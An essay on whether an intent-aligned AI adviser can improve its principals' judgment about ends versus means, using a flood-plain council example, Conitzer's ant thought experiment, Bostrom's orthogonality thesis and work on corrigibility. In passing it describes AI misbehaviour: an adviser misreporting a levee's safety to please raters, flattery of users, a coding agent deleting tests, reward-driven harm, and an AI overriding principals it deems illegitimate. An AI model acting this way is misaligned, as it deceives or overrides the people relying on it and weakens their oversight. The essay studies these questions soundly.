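# Can AI Add Wisdom Its Principals Lack? Wisdom About Ends and Wisdom About Means

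## The argument and the two kinds of wisdom

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety put much of their effort into alignment, which in one common sense means getting an AI system to pursue the aims of the people it works for. The conservation-of-wisdom argument starts from the assumption that they succeed. Its conclusion, the conservation claim, is that an aligned AI system still cannot add wisdom that those people lack. If so, a reckless government with a well-aligned AI system would be just as reckless, but with more power, and a civilisation could solve the alignment problem and still do badly. No published work seems to have introduced the label "conservation of wisdom", although several writers have stated parts of the idea.

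The argument depends largely on what "wisdom" means. An heir who cares only about humiliating his brother has poor judgment about what to want. An heir who wants to keep the family farm, and loses it by borrowing against it to buy lottery tickets, has a reasonable goal but poor judgment about how to achieve it. A loyal adviser might be able to help the second heir but not the first.

### Principals and intent alignment

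A principal is the person or group an AI system acts for and whose wishes its makers built it to serve. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word in much this way. Claude should give weight to its principals' instructions and act on their behalf. Other people's interests may count too, but those people give no instructions. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should treat the other party honestly and considerately without representing its side.

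Intent alignment is the sense of alignment that matters most for the argument. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that an AI system "is trying to do what you want it to do". His earlier essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what their employer wants. The assistant may still misread an instruction, miss a side effect or be wrong about the employer's tastes. If the assistant goes out to buy apples because they think the employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned. The assistant is trying to do what the employer wants and is only mistaken about what that is.

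Alignment in this sense is about motive. Christiano says that more knowledge or ability would make the assistant better at its job but not more aligned. An aligned system may therefore know far more than its principal about levees or anything else. Christiano also separates the problem of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right. He writes that an aligned system would try to work that out and, like a human, might fail.

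So the conservation claim is not part of the definition of intent alignment, and anyone who believes it needs an argument. (Some writers also use "aligned" more broadly, for a system that pursues its principal's goals whether or not the principal intended it to.)

### The premises

The argument can run as follows.

1. An aligned AI system serves the aims of its principals.
2. Those aims are therefore the standard for its choices. It prefers one plan to another because that plan does better by those aims.
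3. The principals lack wisdom in some respect.
4. The standard therefore has the same lack, and the system has no other standard with which to correct it.
5. The lack therefore passes into the outcome, however capable the system is.

The first premise is close to a definition, and few people would dispute the third for any actual government. Whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on step 4.

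Published versions of the idea tend to concern aims. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the usual definition of intent alignment covers only the relation between a human principal and the AI system, not society at large. The post treats work on intent alignment as at best a distraction from aligning AI with society. The wider complaint that intent alignment is not enough also concerns scale. When tools are weak, a person with bad aims does limited damage, and others have time to object. A powerful system that faithfully serves the same aims removes much of this protection, so an error in the aims does more harm as the system improves.

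*Finding the Wisdom to Build Safe AI* starts with the people who build the systems. Its author plans to become wiser, then help people in AI safety become wiser, in the hope that they can then build AI that is wise as well as aligned. That order makes sense if a machine's wisdom has to come from its makers. But makers and principals can be different people, so the plan resembles the conservation claim without directly supporting it. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises a more theoretical doubt. Its author has become less hopeful that AI systems will be both aligned with humans and highly competent at philosophy, partly because nobody has settled what values are, and good alignment research seems to need a correct answer. The author is unsure how much weight to put on this.

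None of these writers quite says that an aligned system cannot improve its principals' practical judgment. An example helps show whether the five steps also support that claim.

### A council and a flood plain

In a hypothetical case, a town council, the principal, asks an AI system whether to build houses on a flood plain, the low ground that a river covers when it runs high.

The council overrates its levee, the embankment that keeps the river out. It does not care about the people who live downstream, and it wants the town to "thrive" without knowing what that would involve.

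An end, or terminal value, is something a person wants for its own sake. A means, or instrumental value, is something a person wants because it serves an end. The council wants the levee only because it keeps houses dry, so the council's overconfidence is an error about means. Its indifference to the people downstream is a defect in its ends, at least to anyone who thinks those people matter. "Thriving" is also an end, but an unspecified one. Specification means settling what a vague end consists of, which here might be more residents, higher wages, or a town that the present residents' children can afford to stay in.

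Wisdom about means is good practical judgment and strategy in pursuit of given ends, and wisdom about ends is good judgment about what is worth wanting for its own sake. The distinction is older than the alignment debate. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, complained in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that Americans had plenty of "know-how" and too little "know-what". In the passage, which the blog post *QOTD : a lack of "know-what"* (2011) reproduces, know-what is the quality by which people determine "not only how to accomplish our purposes, but what our purposes are to be". As the words "not only" show, Wiener's know-what includes some judgment about means as well, and whether practical wisdom divides into two parts at all is disputed. Everyday usage doesn't separate the two cleanly either. Anthropic, for instance, writes of the wisdom to translate good values and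 knowledge into good actions, which treats wisdom as mostly about means.

Some made-up numbers illustrate where the two kinds of wisdom diverge in the argument. Suppose the town gains 100 units from the new houses if the levee holds and loses 400 if it fails. With a chance of failure *p*, the expected value to the town is 100(1 − *p*) − 400*p*, or 100 − 500*p*. The council believes that *p* is 2 per cent, but it is actually 20 per cent. Raising the levee would cost 20 units and reduce the true chance to 2 per cent, but it would also push floodwater onto the villages downstream, where the expected damage is 100 units. The council could instead build fewer houses on a ridge above the town, for a guaranteed gain of 60 units.

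| Plan | Value to the town, as the council sees it | True expected value to the town | Expected damage downstream | True value, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood plain, levee as it is | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flood plain, levee raised | 80 at most | 70 | 100 | −30 |
| Ridge | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Without advice, the council builds behind the existing levee. An adviser that shares the council's aims and knows the true odds would recommend raising the levee, and if the council listens, the town gains 70. Step 4 of the argument fails here because the council's mistake about levees was in its beliefs, not its aims. The adviser's plan serves those aims better than the council's own plan does, even though sharing them was supposed to pass on the council's lack of wisdom.

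The broad reading of the conservation claim, on which it covers means as well as ends, needs another premise. The most likely one is about uptake, which is when a principal asks for, recognises and acts on good advice. If uptake requires the same judgment that the council lacks, the adviser's knowledge may never affect the council's decision.

For ends, step 4 needs no such help. The adviser leaves out the damage downstream because it counts only what the council wants. Better knowledge of levees even lowers the wider count, from 0 to −30, when the council takes the advice. With other numbers the villages would have been spared, so the table is not evidence of how often this happens. It does show how becoming much better at getting what it wants could leave a civilisation worse off by a standard it does not hold. The ends-only reading is the view that the claim is true of ends and false of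 means.

The unspecified end fits neither pattern. Every figure in the table depends on somebody having already decided what thriving is. If the council, after thinking it over, would care mostly about keeping the meadows by the river, the houses on the flood plain may never have been worth 100.

### Humans in the service of ants

The longest published treatment of a loyal helper with limited principals is Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI. It is a thought experiment in which ants have somehow aligned humans with ant interests. The humans stand in for superintelligent AI and the ants for us. Aligned humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what we would consider good care of ants. Conitzer assumes that the alignment succeeds technically and asks whether the ants should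 be pleased with the result. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans.

In the first memoir, the humans are good at building bridges for their colony and spearing anteaters, but they never develop a theory of infectious disease, so when ants start dying in large numbers nobody knows what to do. The humans in a later memoir have studied disease in their spare time and soon identify a fungus, but they still only build bridges and spear anteaters for the ants, and the colonies collapse. Other humans are allowed only to pass on information. They can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection to them. A further group is allowed to act on its own theories as long as the ants could recognise each action. These humans can steer an infected ant away from the nest but cannot use an antifungal, and many of their colonies die too.

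The ants in these stories presumably want their colonies to live, so they lack a means, and that lack does affect the outcome. But in every memoir except the first, the helpers have the knowledge the ants lack, and a rule about which actions they may take or which kind of help they may give stops them from using it. Intent alignment as Christiano defines it includes no such rule, so the stories support the broad reading less than they first seem to. Conitzer does supply a motive for the rule. In his second memoir, the humans have fewer restrictions and a badly chosen reward, and they farm anteaters on a vast scale for the satisfaction of killing them. The ants could not have foreseen this and could not understand it afterwards. Principals who cannot check what a helper is doing have reason to forbid whatever they cannot follow, but that would block the antifungal as well as the anteater farms.

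Two of the memoirs bear on ends. In one, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and do as they see fit everywhere else. They fill Mars with laboratories and work on steering the Earth to safety as the sun changes. The ants get enormous practical capability, but it serves ends that nobody may revise. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if that meant a slightly different ant hill. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to answer such questions by working out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Conitzer doubts that this question is meaningful, since an ant that could grasp the options would have to be a different sort of creature. He observes that if the Council simply decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view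 of what is good for ants more than anything the ants want, and people do not usually think of alignment that way. This is the nearest he comes to the conservation claim for ends: whatever wisdom the helpers bring to the choice of ends is theirs, and acting on it looks like something other than alignment.

The analogy only partly fits the council, because councillors can follow an explanation of why levees fail, while ants cannot follow one of infectious disease. Conitzer allows that people could "usefully weigh in on decisions", with enough effort and help, if AI ends up only somewhat ahead of them. He finds it hard to be confident that superintelligent AI would stay within that range. But a town does not need superintelligence for advice about a river, so it is in the easier position.

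### Which defects could an aligned adviser repair?

Even in the levee case, which looks like the simplest, it may not be enough for the adviser to be right. The adviser has the true odds and the council would want them, but the council asked whether to build on the flood plain, not how good its levee was. Its members may have grown up behind that levee and trust it more than any forecast, so they might need good judgment to see that the adviser is right.

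The adviser could tell the council how many villagers downstream a raised levee would flood. Some councillors may never have thought about the flooding, and might find that they cared all along. Others might hear the figure and feel nothing, which raises Hume's question of whether facts alone can settle what one ought to want. It is also unclear whether an adviser that kept pressing the point would still be working for the council.

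"Thrive" may be the hardest of the three to place. Christiano says that an aligned system would try to clarify what its principal wants, weighing how much the decision matters and how annoying it would be to ask. He counts making sense of "what H wants", where H is the human principal, as part of the alignment problem. So asking the council about wages, meadows and children is part of the adviser's job. After that conversation, the council may have its first clear idea of a thriving town. But the councillors themselves may not be able to tell whether the adviser found out what they wanted or gave them something new to want.

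## The view that the claim holds only for ends

On the ends-only reading, a loyal adviser can correct the council's opinion of its levee but not its indifference to the villages downstream. People who hold this view can point to a difference in how the two errors might be discovered. An engineer can drill into the levee or look up how often similar ones have failed, and her findings don't depend on what the council believes or wants. Those findings can't show that the council ought to care about the villages. Even if the villages flood just as the adviser forecast, councillors who were untroubled by the forecast may still not care.

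### Learning about means from other people

The adviser takes its aims from the council, but it can take its knowledge from engineers, river gauges and the records of other towns. It could even learn good judgment from people the council has never met. Leong favours imitation learning in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, with developers training a separate model on demonstrations by each person they consider wise. A foolish council could then consult a model that reasons like someone quite unlike any of its members.

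But such an adviser might also pick up the values of the people it imitates. A model that imitates a conservationist would learn how she weighs evidence, and would probably also acquire her love of wetlands. A loyal adviser to the council would need the first without the second, and it is unclear whether training can separate them.

Checking advice against the world is also harder for some questions than for others. In a second essay, *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Chris Leong grants that intelligence is easier to train than wisdom, because developers can use problems with known solutions, or a simulator. He thinks they can still use such methods for wisdom if they take more care. A chess program gets a clear result after every game, but a town that adopts a fifty-year plan waits decades for a single result and never sees what the other plans would have done.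 So even where experience could in principle correct an error about means, the correction may come too late to be much use.

Even so, an adviser might add the most to large plans. Both of Leong's essays won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* lists Rudolf Laine as the top prize winner, for essays on wisdom, "amortised optimisation" and AI. Amortised optimisation means distilling much past experience into a rule that takes little effort to apply later. For example, a sailor might avoid a strait in November because generations of sailors have drowned there, rather than search directly by working out every possible route afresh.

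Comparing every possible plan soon becomes hopeless for big decisions, since ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion plans. A strategist can reduce the number by using lessons from earlier cases, or by thinking in larger units, such as whole economies instead of single firms. Thinking in larger units only works if the strategist knows how those units behave, which takes either a lot of history or a good model of their parts. An AI system could help with all of this, because it can read more history than any government's staff and run scenario exercises cheaply enough for a government to try many. History helps less with something new, such as the arrival of very advanced AI, so there the strategist has to rely more on models.

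A plan can also fail because the planner misunderstands the problem, and an AI adviser could do harm by prolonging the misunderstanding. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept their predictions accurate by adding epicycles, small circles riding on larger ones. The growing complexity was one reason to look for a better theory. An AI assistant that added the epicycles in the background might have left astronomers content with the old theory for longer. This is consistent with the ends-only reading, on which an aligned adviser can improve on its principal's judgment about means but may not always do so.

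Some hopes for AI advice require only that AI add wisdom about means. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, argues that advisers with reliable and shared methods for finding the truth would probably identify existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, and help people coordinate a response. Almost everyone already wants to survive, so the advisers would not have to improve anyone's ends. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* suggests work on AI's strategic competence to people who are fairly confident that near-human-level systems will be aligned but worry about the transition to advanced AI as a whole. If the claim covered means as well as ends, this work would be a poor bet, because the aligned systems would be no better at strategy than the people they served.

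### Why loyalty protects the end

The adviser might try to talk the council out of one of its ends by arguing that the end gets in the way of something the council cares about more. It is then still working for the council, because it is pointing out a bad trade between things the council already wants. Or it might appeal to something the council does not want at all, such as the safety of the villages. It is then judging the council by a standard that its loyalty to the council does not supply. Either way, a loyal adviser never replaces an end for which the council has no deeper reason.

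Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes a similar asymmetry in an agent pursuing its own goals. The agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, because they matter only for what they lead to. But it normally has a reason to keep its final goals, since a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. The council would stop relying on the levee if it learned that the levee leaks, but it has no similar reason to stop wanting a thriving town.

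Bostrom's paper is better known for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. One of his examples is a system whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. If the system became more intelligent, it would find better ways to count sand, but intelligence alone would not lead it to conclude that counting sand is pointless.

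The philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire can be used to support the thesis. If he was right, a system could learn every fact about what is good and still not care. Bostrom doesn't rely on this view, because even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a highly intelligent system might never form them. Such a system might also be so unlike a human mind that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

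Bostrom also sets aside the question of whether some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. A loyal adviser with the same skills would help him book surgery without anaesthetic for a Tuesday.

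Orthogonality supports the ends-only reading because it means we cannot assume that a system clever enough to fix the council's engineering will also have decent aims, or that a council will come to care about its neighbours as it gets cleverer. Bostrom warns against expecting a superintelligence to share the values that people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence and humility.

But the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how likely they are. Bostrom allows that people might deliberately build a superintelligence that values human welfare or moral goodness. Such a system could have better ends than the council. Its alignment with the council would stop it from acting on them, so orthogonality alone does not establish the conservation claim, even for ends.

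Bostrom's discussion of information shows that its value also depends on whose ends are used to measure it. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decision with it, minus that of the best decision without it. Under the usual idealisations, this can't be negative for the person deciding, but it can easily be negative for somebody else, as it was for the villages when the council learned the true odds on its levee.

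The ends-only reading also has an exception. Bostrom notes that an agent can have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. A councillor who asks for help becoming more compassionate is asking for help changing her ends, and an adviser that helps her is being perfectly loyal. Bostrom adds that people may let their final goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are. The ends-only reading therefore holds best when a principal knows its final goals and is satisfied with them, and perhaps few principals meet both conditions.

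### Advisers that help people to fulfil their values

Leong is enthusiastic about wise AI but still accepts much of the ends-only reading. In his *Summary* of *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, he reports their proposal that developers align AI systems to good metacognitive strategies instead of to the "right" values. Metacognition is the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, for example by noticing how little one knows. In the discussion below the summary, a commenter objects that wisdom in this sense is "an aid to fulfilling your values, not a definition of those values". Leong agrees that it does not define them, but adds that a wise AI adviser could help people figure out what their values are, much as a wise human could.

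For the council, that would mean specifying what a thriving town is. This is a kind of help with ends, but the adviser is looking for an answer that is in some sense the council's own.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues are more hopeful. They point to evidence that people with wise metacognition care more about the common good, and suggest that machines with the same habits might be less likely to pursue dangerous subgoals. Leong is sceptical because he believes the orthogonality thesis and sees no reason why it would not apply to wisdom. The evidence is about humans, most of whom already have some concern for others that careful thinking can bring out. It gives little reason to expect concern from a machine that starts with none, or from a council that really has none, though it suggests that such councils may be rare.

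Leong's idea of a wisdom explosion is harder to fit into the ends-only reading. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Leong proposes pursuing a similar process with wisdom, in a system of people and AI or in a cluster of organisations. He expects wisdom to build on itself, because a wiser person is better at telling good advice from bad and at spotting assumptions that need questioning. The AI would advise the humans, who would keep the agency.

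Leong also thinks reckless people would struggle to start such a process, since it probably needs some minimum of wisdom from its human operators. If they did get hold of the technology, he says, it might make them realise their own foolishness. They might then delete the model or hand it to somebody more responsible.

Such a conversion could change a company's ends or only its means. If a company that wants its staff to live learns that its race to build dangerous AI will probably kill them, it has learned something about means. If it comes to care about strangers it had been willing to endanger, its ends have changed. Leong deliberately uses wisdom in a broad sense that doesn't separate the two. The ends-only reading can explain a change of means but not a change of ends.

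### A machine layer that questions objectives

An AI system could offer more than loyal service if developers built some questioning of goals into it, as Chang (2026) proposes in the position paper *Architectural Wisdom*. For Chang, intelligence optimises a given objective, whereas wisdom governs whether to optimise it and within what limits. Others draw nearly the same distinction, between being able to achieve goals and having good ones. Chang bases the separation partly on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and concludes that developers have to install wisdom because it will not emerge from greater capability alone.

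Chang's proposed layer sits above the optimising system. Before the system acts, the layer must make explicit how far ahead it counts consequences, whose welfare it counts, and which losses would be irreversible. It may not silently set any of these to zero. It then reshapes the objective and checks whether the action is admissible "under legitimate governance". If the checks conflict, a controller can revise the objective, take a reversible holding action, refuse, or escalate to people. Humans also govern the procedures for changing the layer's own rules. He says the layer cannot replace human moral agency.

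With the council's plan, asking whose welfare counts would immediately bring up the villages. The system might hold off raising the levee and refer the matter to people, but the result depends on which people. If the case goes back to the council, the council can record that the villages don't count and carry on. If it goes to a regional river authority, the villages may be safe, but the council is no longer the only principal. The machine doesn't decide that the villages matter in either case, so the proposal is closer to the ends-only reading than it first looks.

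Chang goes further when he discusses a whistleblower whose employer is defrauding the public. He thinks a wise system must test whether an authority is legitimate, not just whether it gave permission. He would check for proper procedure, real accountability and the absence of signs that wrongdoers have captured the institution, and he admits that this test will not settle every case. A system that used it to refuse its principal would be applying a standard its designers chose. The system could block some bad ends, but only by being less loyal than the conservation argument assumes.

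Some of Chang's examples are not really about ends. In one, a patient keeps taking painkillers for a bad back until the damage is beyond repair. In another, a coding agent is told to clean up a repository, the files that make up a program, and deletes the tests that would have revealed faults. But presumably the patient wanted a healthy back and the programmer wanted a program that worked. An adviser who was not allowed to question anyone's ends could have prevented both mistakes by understanding what each person wanted. Chang's example of social media companies fits his distinction better. A company that maximises the time people spend on its platform might continue even after learning exactly how this harms adolescents and public debate.

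Chang has not yet given formulas for the six quantities that the layer is supposed to compute, or tested the layer on a real system. The paper describes where in a machine one might put the questioning of objectives. No one yet knows whether the questioning would improve anyone's decisions.

### What better means are worth

If AI improves a civilisation's means and leaves its ends alone, the result depends on how good the ends were. A simple model makes this easier to see. The principal has the right end with probability *p*. Its means succeed with probability *m*, whichever end it has. Achieving a right end counts as +1, achieving a wrong one as −1, and failure as 0. The expected value is then

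*mp* − *m*(1 − *p*) = *m*(2*p* − 1).

Suppose an adviser raises *m* from 0.3 to 0.9.

| Chance that the end is right (*p*) | Expected value without the adviser (*m* = 0.3) | Expected value with the adviser (*m* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

The adviser triples the good done by a principal that is usually right about ends and the harm done by one that is usually wrong. Good ends also become more valuable as means improve. Raising *p* by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the expected value when *m* is 0.3, but 0.18 when *m* is 0.9. So someone who accepts the ends-only reading has a reason to work on ends before powerful advisers arrive, if they can.

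The turning point is at 0.5 only because, in the model, achieving a wrong end does as much harm as achieving a right one does good. If achieving a wrong end did 4 units of harm, as it might when a ruler wants permanent control over everyone else, the expected value would be *m*(5*p* − 4). Better means would then help only if *p* were above 0.8. For a principal with *p* at 0.7, they would lower the expected value from −0.15 to −0.45.

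Failure can also be disastrous rather than neutral, as when a town fails to survive a flood. Because almost everybody shares the aim of surviving, *p* is close to 1 and better means are almost entirely beneficial. This is the situation Goldhaber has in mind. How pessimistic the ends-only reading should make us therefore depends on how much of a civilisation's trouble comes from bad ends rather than bad planning, and the model takes *p* as given.

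The model also leaves out ends that are only partly right, such as the council's wish for a thriving town. Most ends are probably like this. They are easy to include by scoring each end from −1 to 1 for how good it would be to achieve, and using the average score in place of 2*p* − 1. But the score may fall as the means improve, because weak tools no longer limit the damage to the neighbours.

Suppose people notice a wrong end in time with probability *q* and stop, for a value of 0. The expected value becomes *m*[*p* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]. With *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.5, it rises from 0.03 to 0.09 when the adviser arrives, so better means help even a principal whose ends are usually wrong. But a principal that gets things done faster has less time to notice. If *q* fell to 0.2 as *m* rose to 0.9, the expected value would drop from 0.03 to about −0.07. An adviser could counter this by showing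 people early where a plan is heading, which takes only knowledge of means.

Finally, the model takes uptake for granted. Without it, *m* stays at 0.3 however good the adviser is.

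## The view that the claim holds for practical judgment too

The simplest reason to think the conservation claim covers means as well as ends is that principals may not take up good advice. The council makes the decision, however much the adviser knows about rivers.

On the broad reading, though, an aligned system *cannot* add practical wisdom. The fact that many people ignore good advice shows only that such advice often does not help. An argument for the broad reading must also explain why no adviser could do better.

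### Advice that an unwise principal cannot use

The argument from uptake is about five centuries old. In *The Prince* (1532), Niccolò Machiavelli calls it an axiom that "a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice". He concludes that good counsel comes from the prince's wisdom, not the other way around.

Machiavelli's reasons are mostly practical. A prince who lets nobody speak frankly hears only flattery, but if he lets everyone do so, he loses their respect. A wise prince therefore picks a few wise men and lets them speak freely, but only on what he asks about. He has to ask about everything, listen patiently and make up his own mind, all of which takes judgment. Machiavelli contrasts him with the emperor Maximilian, who told nobody his plans. The people around Maximilian learned of them only as he carried them out, and when they objected he gave way, undoing one day what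 he had done the day before.

Machiavelli expects each of a prince's advisers to think of his own interests, and an unwise prince cannot see through them or reconcile their advice. An aligned AI system would have no such interests, although present systems do flatter their users. Machiavelli also allows one exception to his axiom. A prince who happens to hand all his affairs to a single very prudent man may get good government, but not for long, because such a man would soon take the state from him. An adviser that was really trying to do what the prince wanted would not take the state, so the good government might last. The prince would still need luck, or some way to tell a prudent adviser from a merely plausible one.

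A small extension of the earlier model shows how much poor uptake can cost. Let *a* be the chance that the council asks the right question, *r* the chance that it then recognises good advice, and *c* the chance that it acts on advice it has recognised. The chance of uptake is *arc*. If full uptake would raise the council's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9, the actual chance is

0.3 + 0.6*arc*.

With *a*, *r* and *c* all at 0.5, the chance of success is 0.375, so a council that is mediocre at every step loses seven-eighths of what the adviser could have given it. But the adviser can also change these numbers. If it mentions the state of the levee without being asked, as a good employee would, *a* rises to 1 and the chance of success rises to 0.45. The adviser would add nothing only if one of the three numbers were zero and stayed there whatever the adviser did. That might be true of a ruler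 who refuses to consult anyone, but it isn't true of most councils.

### Judging an adviser by its record

Recognising good advice looks like the hardest step, because the council seems to need the knowledge it lacks. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered how a novice could choose between specialists who disagree. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, gives the example of a listener who cannot assess the evidence of two climatologists, and whose impression of their debating skill is an unreliable guide to their knowledge. Goldman's most promising answer is to look at how often each specialist has been right before.

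This can take very little expertise. If a car would not start and runs after a mechanic has worked on it, the owner has some reason to trust the mechanic. The council could do something similar, without learning any hydrology, by counting how often an adviser correctly forecasts whether the river will pass a certain mark. Suppose that one adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and the council does not know which it has. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds that it has the better adviser by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If the odds start even, nine correct forecasts and one wrong one raise them to about 9.6 to 1.

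A council can still misread a record. An adviser that predicts "no flood" every week will nearly always be right, and it takes some understanding to see that such forecasts are too easy to prove anything. The council may also have to judge whether success with small floods says much about a large one. A sceptic can therefore argue that using a record properly takes some of the expertise it was supposed to replace. But it usually takes much less, and one competent agency could check the records for every council on the river.

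When outsiders cannot check a field's results directly, they may still be able to check another field that relies on it. Most people cannot judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anybody can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if outsiders can test neither it nor any field linked to it. Only experts can pick out experts in such a field. Some philosophers have concluded that expert advice there is useless, since those who need it most cannot find it. Nguyen thinks this goes too far, because a person with fairly good judgment may well choose a good adviser. But he doubts that experts can protect people from their own bad judgment. A person with bad moral views will probably choose an adviser who makes those views worse, and will then trust that adviser more. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen to people who are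 neither lazy nor dishonest.

This is probably the best version of the argument from uptake, but it fits ends better than means. Nguyen's most likely islands are morality and aesthetics, and levee building is far from being one. Long-term strategy is somewhere in between. He uses "cognitive swamp" for a field that outsiders can check only with great difficulty, and suggests high finance before the mortgage crash as an example. A council choosing a fifty-year plan may be in a swamp. It could easily pick a bad adviser, though picking a good one is still possible.

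### Unwise principals of corrigible AI

The same disagreement has come up over corrigible AI, which accepts correction from the people in charge of it. Potham and Harms (2025) propose building AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated principals to guide, correct and control them. The principals can then notice and correct a model's misunderstandings.

That works only if the principals can notice. *Corrigibility scales to value alignment*, a post that defends the proposal, quotes Max Harms's own worry that the safety comes from wise oversight. Harms says a preschooler could not vet his plans, even if he sincerely wanted the child to be able to fix his mistakes. He sees perhaps a 25 per cent chance that people will need a corrigible system too fast and complex for a team of wise operators to verify.

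The post replies that principals do not have to understand every plan. A driver who trusts a mechanic to be honest does not need to understand why better wheel alignment saves fuel. As evidence builds up that the AI is helpful, the principal should trust it more and become less likely to do something foolish against its advice. The principal can also test the AI's honesty in several ways, including by inspecting its internal workings, which nobody can do with a mechanic. The post admits that the benefits depend on how reasonable the principal is, and that principals might get into the habit of approving everything.

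A commenter objects that "you don't get behavior any wiser or more moral than the principal". As a statement about morality, this is close to the ends-only reading, but "wiser" extends it to practical judgment. Another commenter says that a corrigible system whose principal is making a mistake would work out what the principal meant, warn of the consequences, and go ahead if the principal still insisted. On that description, a council determined to build behind a bad levee could do so, but many councils would change their plans after the warning and so act more wisely than they would have alone.

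The first commenter also worries about several principals, each with an obedient superintelligence, who do not want humanity to die out but do not want to lose a contest for power either. Better advice to each of them might not prevent a disaster. Suppose two governments are in a standoff. If one stands firm and the other gives way, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both give way, neither gains or loses, and if both stand firm, each loses 10. When a government's rival stands firm with probability *q*, standing firm is worth 1 − 11*q* and giving way is worth −*q*. These are equal at *q* = 0.1, so in the symmetric equilibrium each government stands firm a tenth of the time, and both stand firm in one standoff out of a hundred. Even if both governments calculate perfectly, the chance that this happens at least once in a hundred standoffs is about 63 per cent.

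The trouble here comes from opposed aims and the lack of an agreement, not really from a failure to improve anyone's judgment. *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* expresses the hope that corrigible systems would prioritize a worldwide agreement to slow whatever was driving such a race. For governments that want to survive, advice to make such an agreement would be about means, and they might take it.

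A corrigible system could also make uptake worse. Rulers now need other people to carry out their plans, so they have to listen to somebody, and good ideas often reach them that way. Maximilian's courtiers could obstruct him. If a system had done their work, he would not have needed them and might never have heard their objections. People have managed to learn so far, and they might keep learning with better help and more time if many of them had that help. But if a single group had it and did not care to listen, the rest of the world's good judgment would have little influence.

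*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) recommends moving away from unconditional obedience to one principal, partly for the sake of moral progress. The essay, which its author calls highly speculative, proposes a constitutional mechanism to protect the people and institutions that moral philosophy needs to keep developing. The mechanism might also protect practical judgment, because people who can argue about ends can usually object to a bad plan too.

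### Training on people's judgment

The example so far assumes that the adviser has good advice to give. It may not, depending on what its developers could train it on. For river forecasts, they can compare the system's predictions with what the river does. A fifty-year plan has no result they can use in time, so they may have to ask people to rate the system's answers, and the system will learn to give answers that people rate highly. If the raters overestimate levees, they will reward the system for overestimating them too.

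But a system trained in this way can end up with better or worse judgment than its raters. Suppose that raters compare a sound plan with a flashy one, and that each rater prefers the sound plan 60 per cent of the time. If a system learns to win as many comparisons as possible, and has enough ratings to learn which plan usually wins, it will always offer the sound plan and so do better than any of its raters. If each rater prefers the sound plan only 40 per cent of the time, the system will always offer the flashy one and do worse than all of them. Training can therefore remove errors that raters make at random, but it strengthens errors they tend to share.

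It also matters whether the system believes what it says. If it can tell that the levee is weak but says otherwise because raters like reassurance, it is not trying to do what the council wants, so it is not aligned by Christiano's definition. That would be a serious failure, but the conservation claim is only about aligned systems. A system that has come to share its raters' confidence in levees could still be aligned, like Christiano's apple-buying assistant. Only this second kind of error supports the broad reading, and even then it is the raters who lack the wisdom, and they may never have met the council.

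In *Finding the Wisdom to Build Safe AI*, Gordon Worley argues for making AI researchers wiser first. He thinks it would be hard to know what a wise AI needs without being wise oneself, just as it would be hard to develop a good decision theory for AI without being able to reason about expected value in games. He defines wisdom roughly as doing the right thing at the right time for the right reasons, where the right thing is whatever leads to outcomes we like on reflection. Since nobody can work out every consequence, wise people depend on good rules of thumb, and humility and kindness are the two that have helped him most.

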